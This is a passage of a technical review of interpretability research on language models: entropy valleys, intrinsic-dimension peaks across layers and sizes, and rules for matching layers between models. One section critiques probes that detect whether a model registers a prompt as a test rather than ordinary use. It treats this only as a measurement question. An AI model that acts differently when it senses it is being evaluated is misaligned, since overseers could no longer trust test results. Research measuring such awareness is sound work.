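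Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by intervening on Llama-3-8B. They removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, which kept the length of that token's vector within a factor of two of the others. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2-7B, the huge activations develop in more than one step, and the valley disappeared only when they blocked every step.

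The intervention also removed attention sinks, in which attention heads focus on the first token. The first token adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so a head that focuses on it has almost no effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore propose that the huge activations both compress the states and stop the tokens from mixing. They base the middle stage of their mix–compress–refine scheme on this proposal.

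The evidence that the activations cause the valley is strong, but the word "compression" is misleading. In the example with 100 tokens, the other 99 states lose no information when the first one grows. States from the middle layers gave the best results on tasks such as classifying and grouping texts, but this doesn't show that compression helps, because the valley could exist even if the states used for those tasks were no simpler than before. Recalculating the entropy without the first token would show how much the remaining states contract.

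### How a peak and a valley can both be right

The valley and the ID peak mostly describe different sets of vectors. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare the tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of thousands of texts. The huge first-token state isn't one of those last tokens, so its length can't directly change the distances between them.

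Entropy also depends on whether the average state is subtracted first. Adding the same large vector to every state leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect ID, but it can sharply reduce entropy if the average isn't subtracted. For example, if states have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.8, as in Pythia, about 80% of their total squared length lies along one shared direction.

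In the available comparisons, linear measures of last-token states show a hump, rather than the valley expected if the disagreement came mainly from linear measures failing where nonlinear ones work. Chun and colleagues calculated the participation ratio of last-token states in a Llama 3 model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. It rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Correcting for the small number of sentences raised the values and revealed more detail, but the uncorrected curve had the same overall shape. Kim's survey of activity inside the MLPs also usually found higher linear dimension in the middle layers.

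| Source | Vectors compared | Measure | Average subtracted? | Shape with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of many texts | ID (GRIDE) | Makes no difference | Peak |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of many texts | Entropy | Yes | Peak |
| Chun and colleagues | Last tokens of many texts | Participation ratio | Yes | Peak |
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy | No | Valley |
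| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Entropy | No | Valley |

Randomizing the text provides further evidence that the two groups measure different things. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones, entropy rose, especially in the first layers, because the tokens within a text became more varied. But when Cheng and colleagues shuffled their texts, the ID fell.

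Linear and nonlinear measures can still disagree about the same vectors. Suppose 10,000 last-token states vary with a standard deviation of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 20 others. The participation ratio is about 1.004, because nearly all the variance lies in the long direction. But a state near the centre has more than 200 others within three units of it along that direction, and its distances to them depend heavily on the other 20 directions. A nearest-neighbour estimate would therefore be far above 1. Trained models have coordinates with extreme variance, so a dip in a linear measure doesn't show that the states have become simpler locally.

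Averaging all the tokens in each text, as Valeriani and colleagues did, can let the huge activations affect an ID estimate. If the first token's state is 1,000 units long and every other state is 1 unit long, the first token contributes 50 units to the average of a 20-token text and 47.6 to that of a 21-token text. This difference of 2.4 units is larger than any the remaining tokens could make. Distances between texts would then mostly reflect their lengths, so the ID would be low. This might have contributed to the valley they found in Llama-2-70B, if their averages included such a token. However, neighbours in that valley were especially likely to share the same sentiment, which would be surprising if text length dominated the distances.

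### Which claims about the peak survive

The absolute ID values depend on the neighbourhood scale and on how many different words end the texts, and they are too low when the true dimension is high, so an ID of 15 doesn't mean that a layer represents 15 properties of a text. Comparisons of peak height between datasets are also doubtful unless the final words match. For example, the peaks on BookCorpus may be lower partly because lower-cased novels end in fewer different words, rather than because they are less like the training data.

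The central peak within one dataset is much more robust. It appears at different neighbourhood scales, and it appears whether the texts all end in the same word or in different words. It also appears in linear measures of last-token states, and it depends on training and coherent text. The best interpretation is that, around these layers, last-token states vary in the most directions that noticeably affect the distances between neighbours. The position of the peak is more reliable than its height, but a second peak near the output needs to be checked for changes in the share of same-word neighbours.

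The peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) is still linked to abstraction in that the two occur at the same depth. The probe results don't use ID estimates, so neither the proof nor the effect of final words undermines them, and the peak is probably real. But if the entropy of last-token states peaks at the same depth, ID may have no special role in abstraction. Repeating the probe comparison with both measures, on texts that all end in different words, would show whether ID predicts better than the simpler entropy measure where grammar and meaning become readable.

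## Whether stages and peaks keep their relative depth as models grow

Within one model, the position of the dimension peak is fairly reliable. Testing whether the peak keeps its relative depth as models grow requires models with different numbers of layers, which many size comparisons don't include. Suppose a peak lies exactly halfway up the smaller model in each pair below. The last two columns show where it would lie in the larger model if it kept its relative depth and if it kept its layer number.

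| Models | Layers | Same relative depth | Same layer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 and 32 | Layer 16 | Layer 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 32 and 36 | Layer 18 | Layer 16 |
| Pythia 160M and 1B | 12 and 16 | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
| OPT 125M and 1.3B | 12 and 24 | Layer 12 | Layer 6 |
| Pythia 160M and 12B | 12 and 36 | Layer 18 | Layer 6 |
| GPT-2 Small and XL | 12 and 48 | Layer 24 | Layer 6 |

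Comparing Pythia 2.8B with 12B does little to distinguish the two possibilities, because an estimated peak can easily move by a layer or two. The GPT-2 pair is the most useful because the two predictions for it are 18 layers apart.

Some signs of the four stages seem to follow relative depth. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint in all 16 of their models, which range from 12 to 48 layers. But another sign, the severe damage from deleting the first layer, stays at layer 1 however many layers follow, so the boundaries between stages don't all have to scale the same way.

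### Three sizes of Pythia

Cheng and colleagues repeated their main measurements on Pythia 2.8B and 12B, using the Wikipedia texts. The intrinsic dimension profiles resembled the one for Pythia 6.9B, and the performance of probes for grammar and meaning again levelled off within the peak. The three models were trained on the same data, so differences in data can't have hidden an effect of size.

This is good evidence that the peak isn't limited to models with about 7 billion parameters, but it barely tests whether the peak keeps its relative depth. In most of the 32-layer models, the peak runs from about layer 7 to layer 20. In the 36-layer Pythia 12B, a peak at the same relative depth would run from about layer 8 to layer 22 or 23. The start would shift by only one layer, which is too little to rely on. The end would shift by two or three layers, which is more informative, but locating it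 depends on finding the inflection point of an estimated curve.

The peak also rose with model size, though not in proportion to hidden width. It rose much more between 2.8B and 6.9B, where the width grows by 60%, than between 6.9B and 12B, where the width grows by 25%. Cheng and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that intrinsic dimension levels off as models get wider. Estimation error may explain part of this levelling off, because nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions more severely than low ones. If so, the true dimension could have kept growing while the estimate levelled off.

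### Do better models peak earlier, or in the same place?

A fixed relative depth is hard to reconcile with the finding that models with earlier peaks predict text better. Larger Pythia models generally predict text better than smaller ones, so if the finding also holds within this family, the peak should start at a smaller relative depth in Pythia 12B than in Pythia 2.8B. Cheng and colleagues describe the profiles as similar and don't report such a shift.

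A small shift could have gone unnoticed, since moving by one layer changes the relative depth by only 0.03. But the late peak in OPT starts about ten layers after the others, a difference of 0.3, and no shift of that size appeared between the Pythia models. The simplest explanation is that the peak's position depends on each family's design or training, and much less on model size.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found that intrinsic dimension tended to peak earlier in the stack in larger models. They gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states at the final token of the prompt, where the model has to choose a letter. They did this for both the residual stream and what each MLP adds to it.

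The same paper also reports that models of different sizes have highly correlated profiles when their layers are matched by relative depth. Larger models could still peak earlier, because correlation is a poor test of position. For example, two identically shaped parabolas, one of them peaking at a relative depth of 0.5, have a correlation of 0.93 over the full depth if their peaks are 0.05 apart, and 0.79 if they are 0.1 apart. In a 32-layer model, 0.1 is about three layers.

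One reason not to apply the result directly to the peaks that Cheng and colleagues found is that the clear hump was in the dimension of the MLP additions. The dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and was closer to rising or falling throughout.

The second is that the peak appeared only where a model did clearly better than guessing. Small models are more likely to guess on hard questions, so a missing or late peak may mean the model can't do the task. The profile also varied by task, with a sharp peak on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and a flatter profile on the science questions of MMLU. A fair comparison of sizes would use questions that all the models can answer about equally well. Ordinary text causes less trouble because every trained model can predict it to some extent.

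### From 12 layers to 48

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) provides a better test of depth, comparing a small and a larger model from each of three families. It uses TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which averages over more neighbours. The table gives the highest estimate from each method, excluding the embedding layer.

| Model | Layers | Hidden width | Peak (TwoNN) | Peak (MLE) |
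|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

In all six models, intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. The middle third of GPT-2 Small is layers 5 to 8, and the middle third of GPT-2 XL is layers 17 to 32, so a peak in the middle third of both models must come at a later layer in GPT-2 XL. But "middle layers" is loose enough that a peak could move from a relative depth of 0.35 to 0.65 and still fit the description.

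Mabrok considers the height of the peak remarkably consistent, because the TwoNN estimates stay between 19 and 22 while the hidden width more than doubles. This seems to conflict with the three Pythia models, whose peaks grew with size. But Mabrok computed each estimate from only about 1,800 states, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 10,000. If those 1,800 states were independent, a TwoNN estimate of 20 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.9. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the states include every token of each passage, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

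The increases within families, from 0.4 to 1.4, are therefore hard to distinguish from noise. MLE gives larger increases, between 10% and 17%. Small samples also make high dimensions look lower than they are, which would shrink real differences between models. So the steady height is weak evidence that size has no effect. Joshi and colleagues also found no strong dependence on size, but their estimates covered a much wider range, from 5 to 37, in models with hidden widths of 768 to 4,096.

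Size can also change the shape of a profile. In earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues on image transformers, the larger models had a minimum at a relative depth of 0.4, followed by a second rise. When a larger model has a second rise that a smaller one lacks, it isn't obvious which parts of the two curves to match, so reporting a single position for "the peak" can be misleading.

### Kim's survey of 58 models

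The broadest evidence comes from Kim's survey of 14 model families. Kim recorded each MLP's expanded activation vector, just before the MLP projects it back down to the hidden width, for about 100,000 tokens. Kim then used PCA to find how many directions were needed to reconstruct these vectors with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals. Dividing this number by the vector's length gives a fraction that can be compared between models.

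In Qwen2.5-3B, the average layer needs 61% of the available directions, or about 6,700. Nearest-neighbour estimates of the residual stream's intrinsic dimension are usually in the tens. The two quantities could rise and fall at the same layers, but Kim's numbers can't confirm where the residual stream's intrinsic dimension peaks.

If the three thirds of the layers came in random order, the middle third would have the highest average about 33% of the time, compared with 76% in the survey. However, models in the same family tend to have similar profiles, so the 58 models are not independent tests.

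The survey supports relative depth over a fixed layer number. The middle third is layers 5 to 8 in the 12-layer Pythia 160M and layers 13 to 24 in the 36-layer Pythia 12B, and Kim doesn't list any Pythia model as an exception to the middle-third peak. Because these ranges don't overlap, the peak can't stay at one layer number, though, as with the GPT-2 pair, it could still drift within the middle third. In every family but BLOOM, the profiles also have a similar shape when plotted against relative depth.

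The pattern comes from training, since a randomly initialized Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the directions on average and its middle layers did not stand out. The choice of text mattered little. In Qwen3-8B, profiles from five English datasets and one Chinese dataset all correlated at 0.94 or higher.

### Which models are exceptions?

Model size can't fully explain the exceptions. Many of them are small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM2-135M and BLOOM-560M, which could mean that a model needs a certain size before its middle layers become distinctive. But Kim also lists OLMo-2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, Llama 3 models at 1B, 3B and 8B, and two Mistral models, the larger of which has 12 billion parameters. Many models smaller than 13B are not exceptions.

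Model family seems to matter more than size. Kim measured how uneven each profile is by taking the standard deviation of the fractions across layers. The standard deviation was between 0.18 and 0.21 in the Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but only 0.08 to 0.11 in the Llama models. Family accounts for about half of the variance in this number over the whole survey. Models of similar size from different families can also differ severalfold in their density of prediction neurons.

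Within most families, larger models have more uneven profiles. Differences in training length and data may explain part of this, and the survey can't separate them from size. Kim followed 21 models through training and found that the unevenness grew at first in 20 of them. It later fell by more than 10% in 10 models, including OLMo-2-1B (60%) and OLMo-2-7B (53%), but in none of the Pythia models. OLMo-2's flat profiles are therefore at least partly a result of later training, and a survey of the models earlier in training might have classified some of them differently.

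The total amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because some small Pythia models received far more training for their size than OLMo-2-7B and still didn't flatten. Kim suggests the learning-rate schedule, the data mix and the architecture as possible causes. Fine-tuning after the main training changed the unevenness by at most 10%.

### How much depends on where and how one measures

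Even within one MLP, the depth with the highest dimension depends on what is measured. Kim repeated the analysis in six models on the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream. This output had a higher dimension in the middle layers of all six, including OLMo-2-7B, which had been an exception when Kim measured the expanded activity. The signals that control which entries of the expanded list are active lacked this pattern in five of the six models.

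The rule for counting directions can matter just as much. When a limit on explained variance replaced cosine similarity, Qwen2.5-3B kept nearly the same profile (r = 0.98). In Gemma-3-4B, the correlation was only 0.31, mainly because a single direction contains more than 90% of the variance in layers 10 and 11. Out of 10,240 directions, these layers had 2,176 and 128 under the explained-variance rule, compared with 8,064 and 8,448 under the cosine rule. As a result, the profile has a deep valley in the middle of the model only under the explained-variance rule.

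Kim tested whether layers at the same relative depth need the same share of the total MLP width in models whose profiles have a similar shape. The test shrinks a model by giving each layer's MLP a new width, with the total fixed, and trains the smaller model to imitate the original. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, widths that followed the model's own profile gave average benchmark scores 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than equal widths. Kim then stretched the profile of Qwen3-8B to fit the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and used it to set Llama's widths.

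| Widths in the smaller Llama-3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama's own profile | 61.7 |
| Equal in every layer | 60.9 |
| Borrowed from Qwen3-8B | 60.5 |
| Llama's own profile turned upside down | 60.5 |

The profile borrowed from Qwen did slightly worse than equal widths, although the two models' profiles correlate at 0.53. They differ visibly in the early layers, where Qwen's profile made the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 between 3,200 and 5,632 entries wide and Llama's own made them at least 10,496. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gap between 60.9 and 60.5 may be noise, but the larger gap to Llama's own profile probably isn't. Two models can both have a broad rise in the middle and still need different widths at the same relative depth.

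### A probe whose best layer moves

The largest change in relative depth appears in probes for evaluation awareness, meaning information that separates test prompts from ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* covers 11 models. The table gives the relative depth of the layer where each model's probe works best and the probe's AUROC there (0.5 is chance).

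| Model | Best relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The paper describes a shift from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones, but the full list is less regular. The smallest Qwen model does best at a relative depth of 0.33, so the best layer moves later and then earlier as model size increases. The result for Gemma 2 27B is barely above chance, which makes its best layer hard to interpret.

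The "best layer" is unstable when several layers score almost equally well. Suppose a probe scores 0.75 near the start of a model and 0.76 near the end, with lower scores in between. If the late score falls by 0.02, the best layer moves from near the end to near the start, even though the model has barely changed. The paper gives the position and height of each maximum but not the scores at the surrounding layers, so we can't tell whether this happened in Qwen.

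Sampling error alone could cause such a jump. With 200 test prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. Two layers tested on the same prompts share some of that error, so the difference between them is more certain than either score, but a lead of 0.01 still wouldn't mean much. Giving the range of layers within 0.02 of the best score would be more informative, as would resampling the prompts many times and recording how often the best layer changes.

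How the probe was built is another reason for caution. Its direction comes from 203 pairs of artificial prompts, each ending in an answer such as "A" or "B", and is the difference between the average state at the answer token for test prompts and for ordinary ones. But the method scores a new prompt by averaging over all its tokens. A layer can therefore do well because the direction happens to work on other tokens too, so the best-scoring layer may not be the one that represents testing most clearly.

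This problem is worst at the very start of the model, where the large Qwen models do best. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. The probe reads each state as it enters the layer, and at layer 1 that state is only the token's embedding. The state of the answer token is then the same for every prompt that ends in "A", whatever came before it. The direction would depend only on how often each letter appeared as the answer, and the score would depend only on which tokens the prompt contained. (If the numbering actually started from 0, one layer would already have run, which is still very little processing.)

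The paper suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early. But it is hard to see how a state that contains no context could encode such a property. More likely, the test prompts differ from ordinary prompts in vocabulary, and the probe detects this difference in the large Qwen models. The same difference may be detectable in the small models, with a later layer doing slightly better.

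So the shift is poor evidence that whole stages move as models grow, but it does make choosing a probe's layer by relative depth alone risky. The best layer of Qwen 2.5 3B is at a relative depth of 0.97. Using the same relative depth in the 14B model would miss its best layer by almost the full depth of the model, although the loss in accuracy might be small.

### Very large models and mixtures of experts

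All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The evaluation-awareness probes stop at 32 billion parameters and Kim's survey at 72 billion. In the survey, unevenness usually grows with model size within a family, but it drops in the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B. One model can't show whether profiles generally flatten at that size, but it is a reason not to extend the trend to larger models. For nearest-neighbour estimates, the closest comparison is a small test of Llama-2-70B by Valeriani and colleagues. They averaged the states of all tokens, so the minimum they found at a relative depth of 0.3 isn't directly comparable with profiles of last-token states.

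Kim doesn't name any mixture-of-experts models, though many recent large models use this design. In these models, a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kim's measurement could be applied to each expert separately or to all the experts in a layer together. Each expert could need few directions for the tokens it receives while the experts together need many, so the profile might have a peak under only one of these approaches. The method of Cheng and colleagues would work without changes, because each token still has one residual stream state per layer. Applying it to a family of such models with clearly different layer counts would test whether peaks keep their relative depth in this design too.

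## What shared profiles imply about corresponding layers

If two models have intrinsic dimension (ID) profiles of the same shape, layers at the same point on the two curves aren't necessarily counterparts. A shared shape is the weakest of three possible similarities. The paired layers might also hold the same information about a text, or do the same work, such as joining "shen", "an" and "igans" into one word.

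Suppose one layer arranges 10,000 texts only by how formal and how positive they are, and a layer in another model arranges them only by length and year of writing. If the four properties are independent and vary smoothly, both layers have an ID of 2. But a text's nearest neighbour in one layer could be anywhere in the other, so the information imbalance (how badly neighbours in one layer predict neighbours in another) is about 1 in both directions. Two models with identical ID profiles could differ this way at every layer.

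Layers that hold the same information may still compute different things, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. One model might compute at layer 6 that "bank" means the side of a river and carry this forward, while another computes it only at layer 15. Layer 15 would then hold the information in both models, but only the second model would have computed it there. Most of the direct evidence compares states, so it is about the information layers hold rather than what they compute.

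### Neighbours at the dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues ran the same texts through their five models and calculated the information imbalance between layers of different models. Scores of 0.1 or less were concentrated between the peak layers of one model and those of another. With 10,000 texts, a score of 0.1 means that a text's nearest neighbour in one layer has an average rank of about 500 in the other, compared with 5,000 by chance. The same score could come from perfect matches for 90% of texts and chance-level ranks for the rest. A score this low shows that the layers share a lot of information, but not that they are interchangeable.

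The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest IDs, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the other models predicted theirs. Between Pythia and OPT, the imbalance was very low in both directions. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak layers of Pythia and OPT contain the other models' representations and are equivalent to each other.

Llama's peak layers could lack some features that Pythia's have, or represent similar features with more noise. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, simulated the second possibility by passing random points through a linear map and adding noise. The original points predicted the neighbours of the noisy copies better than the noisy copies predicted the neighbours of the original points.

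Low imbalance also occurred outside the peaks, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that high intrinsic dimension may be sufficient for similarity between models but not necessary. In OLMo, a wide range of layers shared information with the other models' peak layers, so low imbalance doesn't identify a single corresponding layer.

The first layers of different models may align mostly because they encode which words a text contains. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at the first layer, representations from different models align nearly as well on scrambled sentences as on intact ones. Alignment on scrambled sentences then declines with depth.

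Acevedo and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at equal relative depths. They averaged the states of the last 20 tokens of each text. The two models predicted each other's neighbours best, and about equally well, at intermediate depths up to roughly the midpoint. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama's neighbours far better than Llama predicted DeepSeek-V3's. Layers at the same relative depth can therefore hold quite different amounts of information, even when both models go through a similar middle phase.

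### Nearest neighbours in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the last token's state at every layer. For each text and layer, they found the ten texts with the most similar states. They scored each pair of layers from two models by the share of these neighbours the layers had in common. By chance, two layers would share about 0.05 neighbours out of ten.

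Their opening example follows one text, an article about ice climbing, through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 32 and 42 layers.

| Llama layer | Gemma layer | Relative depths | Layers remaining | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.31 and 0.48 | 22 and 22 | 7 of 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.94 and 0.95 | 2 and 2 | 6 of 10 |

Llama's layers 10 and 30 have no neighbours in common for this text, so the models agree not only because some texts are similar at every depth. The later Llama layer is paired with the later Gemma layer, but the first pair is not at equal relative depth, which would match Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. In both rows, the paired layers are the same number of layers from the output.

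One text isn't enough to show that layer 20 is the best match for layer 10. The match may also be superficial, since many of the neighbours in the first pair end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such common feature in the second pair.

Averaged over all the texts, the most similar layers in two models usually lay at similar relative depths. To test this pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared layer pairs inside a diagonal band with those outside it. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer j of the shallower model falls in the band with these layers of the deeper one:

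j, j + 1, …, j + n − m

Similarity was higher inside the band for every pair of models. With the main settings, the largest p-value was 0.005, even after allowing for the similarity of neighbouring layers.

The test is good evidence that the models go through similar arrangements in the same order, but it can't show which rule for matching layers is right. For Llama's layer 10, the band covers Gemma's layers 10 to 20, which include the layer with the same number (10), the one at the same relative depth (13) and the one at the same distance from the output (20). When one model has 80 layers and the other has 32, the band covers 61% of all possible pairs.

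The comparison of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32, suggests that the ratio between corresponding layers changes with depth. The early layers matched almost one to one, while many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, usually the first 15 to 20, and that the more abstract processing in the middle can be compressed into fewer layers.

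If the first 15 layers match one to one, the last matched pair lies at relative depth 0.19 in Llama and 0.47 in Mistral. Llama's remaining 65 layers would then have to match Mistral's remaining 17, a ratio of nearly four to one. Unless a gap of almost 0.3 in relative depth counts as small, this is hard to reconcile with Wolfram and Schein's statement that the best matches never deviate far from proportional depth.

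They also found that the best matches in the middle layers were about as similar as those near the input and output, so by this measure models' representations are no more alike at the dimension peak than elsewhere. The properties they share there may still be more abstract, but a score based on shared neighbours can't show which properties make the representations similar.

The pattern also depends on the texts. With random strings of 100 characters, early and late layers of different models agreed with each other, because both grouped strings by their last few characters. The middle layers did not agree, and the diagonal pattern disappeared. When one model read English books and the other read German translations, the pattern was still present but weak. So layers that correspond on one kind of text may not correspond on another.

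### Does a deeper model add new steps?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, by Csordás, Manning and Potts, tests whether a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers or does something new. The researchers trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. That makes 1,344 maps. They scored each map by its relative error:

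error = ‖h − f(g)‖ / ‖h‖

The researchers used a map to predict the larger, deeper model's state for a token from the smaller model's state for the same token. Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. If the larger model computed many new things, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

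This experiment can distinguish between the matching rules, which the band test cannot do. Layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond to layer 14 of the larger one if layers match by number, layer 24 if they match by relative depth, and layer 34 if they match by distance from the output. The result supports relative depth, but it covers only one pair of models from the same family.

The diagonal is weaker evidence that the larger model does nothing new, because it shows only which layer of the small model gives the best prediction, and even the best prediction may be incomplete. A relative error of 0.3, for instance, would leave 9% of the squared length unexplained, which could contain new features. The largest coordinates also dominate the error, so a map could score well and still miss many small but useful features.

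Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, studied stretching in a setting where the required steps are known. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with the same upper levels of grammar but different lower ones. With four levels of grammar, predicting the next token optimally takes seven sequential steps. The models' states for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers. When the models had more layers than they needed, this similarity profile stretched over the extra depth.

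This shows that training can spread a fixed computation over spare layers, but in this case the extra layers had nothing new to compute. No such limit on useful computation is known for natural language, so a larger language model may spread the steps it shares with a smaller one over more layers and also add new steps.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) supports stretching in a wider range of models. It estimates effective depth, roughly the number of layers that do more than adjust the output, and finds that the ratio of effective depth to total depth stays stable as models grow. This is closer to evidence about what layers compute than a comparison of their states is, but two models could use the same fraction of their layers for different computations.

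The depth a model uses may also depend on the input. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), models needed more layers to combine information from different tokens when they had to follow a longer chain of relationships. Two corresponding layers could then do the same work on easy problems but not on hard ones.

Doshi and colleagues also get closer to what each layer computes by predicting its state linearly from the previous layer's and keeping only the part they can't predict. In trained language models, this remainder matched neighbours across languages better than the full state did. Comparing remainders between models would reduce the influence of information that a layer merely carries forward.

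### Letting the data choose the layers

All the rules so far pair each layer with a single counterpart. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to reconstruct each layer of one model from a mixture of another model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 42 source-target pairs.

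They scored each method by how often the true state for a prompt was the one closest to the reconstructed state. For the fixed rules in the table, they replaced only the layer weights and trained the rest of the network as before.

| How the layers are matched | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Equal distance from the output | 0.72 | 0.76 | Not applicable |
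| Weights from CKA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Learned weights | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Relative depth was the best fixed rule overall for matching layers, but it scored only slightly better than counting back from the output. Counting back works only when the source model has at least as many layers as the target, so the two scores don't always cover the same combinations. The learned weights helped most between model families, which suggests that a simple rule is safer within one family.

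The learned maps mostly preserved layer order and matched layers at fairly similar relative depths. When two models had different numbers of layers, the maps departed from equal relative depth in the middle. The maps reconstructed each target layer from several neighbouring source layers, and keeping only the most heavily weighted one made the reconstruction much worse.

Some layers may still have a single counterpart. A mixture gives the network more information, so the network could do better with one even if a single source layer were clearly the closest match. The network also learned to use mixtures, so it is at a disadvantage when the researchers restrict it to one layer. The curved shape of the maps is better evidence against a strictly proportional rule.

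### Matching OPT with Llama

OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B are a useful test because both have 32 layers but peak at different depths. Matching by number, by relative depth or by distance from the output gives the same answer, so layer 10 always goes with layer 10. Aligning the peaks instead pairs Llama's layers 7–20 with OPT's layers 17–23. If we stretch one range evenly over the other, the two rules give these pairs:

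| Llama layer | OPT layer at equal relative depth | OPT layer with peaks aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 |

For Llama and OPT, the evidence favours aligning layers by their intrinsic dimension peaks. At layer 10, Llama is in its peak, while OPT is seven layers short of its own. The probe results shift along with the peak, so probes can recover different information from layer 10 in the two models.

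Brain recordings also suggest a difference between the LLaMA and OPT families. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which LLaMA models predicted brain activity best in relatively early layers, while OPT models did so about three-quarters of the way up. In a 32-layer model, that would be around layer 24, just after OPT's dimension peak. Those LLaMA models are predecessors of Llama-3-8B, so this evidence doesn't support an exact pairing of layers.

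The information imbalance results are consistent with aligning the peaks, but they don't establish the specific pairs in the table. Pairing each layer in one peak with each layer in the other gives 98 combinations, four of which (layers 17 to 20) have equal depth. Low values concentrated in this region show that the peaks share information, but they don't show that Llama's layer 10 matches OPT's layer 18 better than OPT's layer 17 or 19. The even stretching is an assumption made only to fill in the table.

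The studies that favour relative depth don't contradict this, because none of them included OPT. When two models peak at the same relative depth, both rules pair nearly the same layers, so evidence for one rule also supports the other. Only models with clearly different peaks can show which rule is better, and OPT is the only model Cheng and colleagues studied whose peak clearly differs from the others.

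The better rule therefore depends on the purpose. Relative depth is a reasonable starting point for comparing sizes within a family, as with the two Qwen models, although layer number may work better for the first layers. For comparing how two families represent grammar and meaning, it is better to align their peaks if these clearly differ, and to match the peaks as whole regions rather than layer by layer.

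Neither rule is enough to transfer a probe from one model to another. Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity, where two sets of states have the same neighbours, from alignment, where they store shared information along the same directions. A linear probe depends on directions, so it can fail even when the two layers' states have the same neighbours. The researcher also needs a map between the two models' coordinates and has to test it on new texts. OPT and Llama have 1,024 possible pairs of layers, fewer than the 1,344 in the Qwen experiment, so fitting a map for every pair and choosing the best one is practical.
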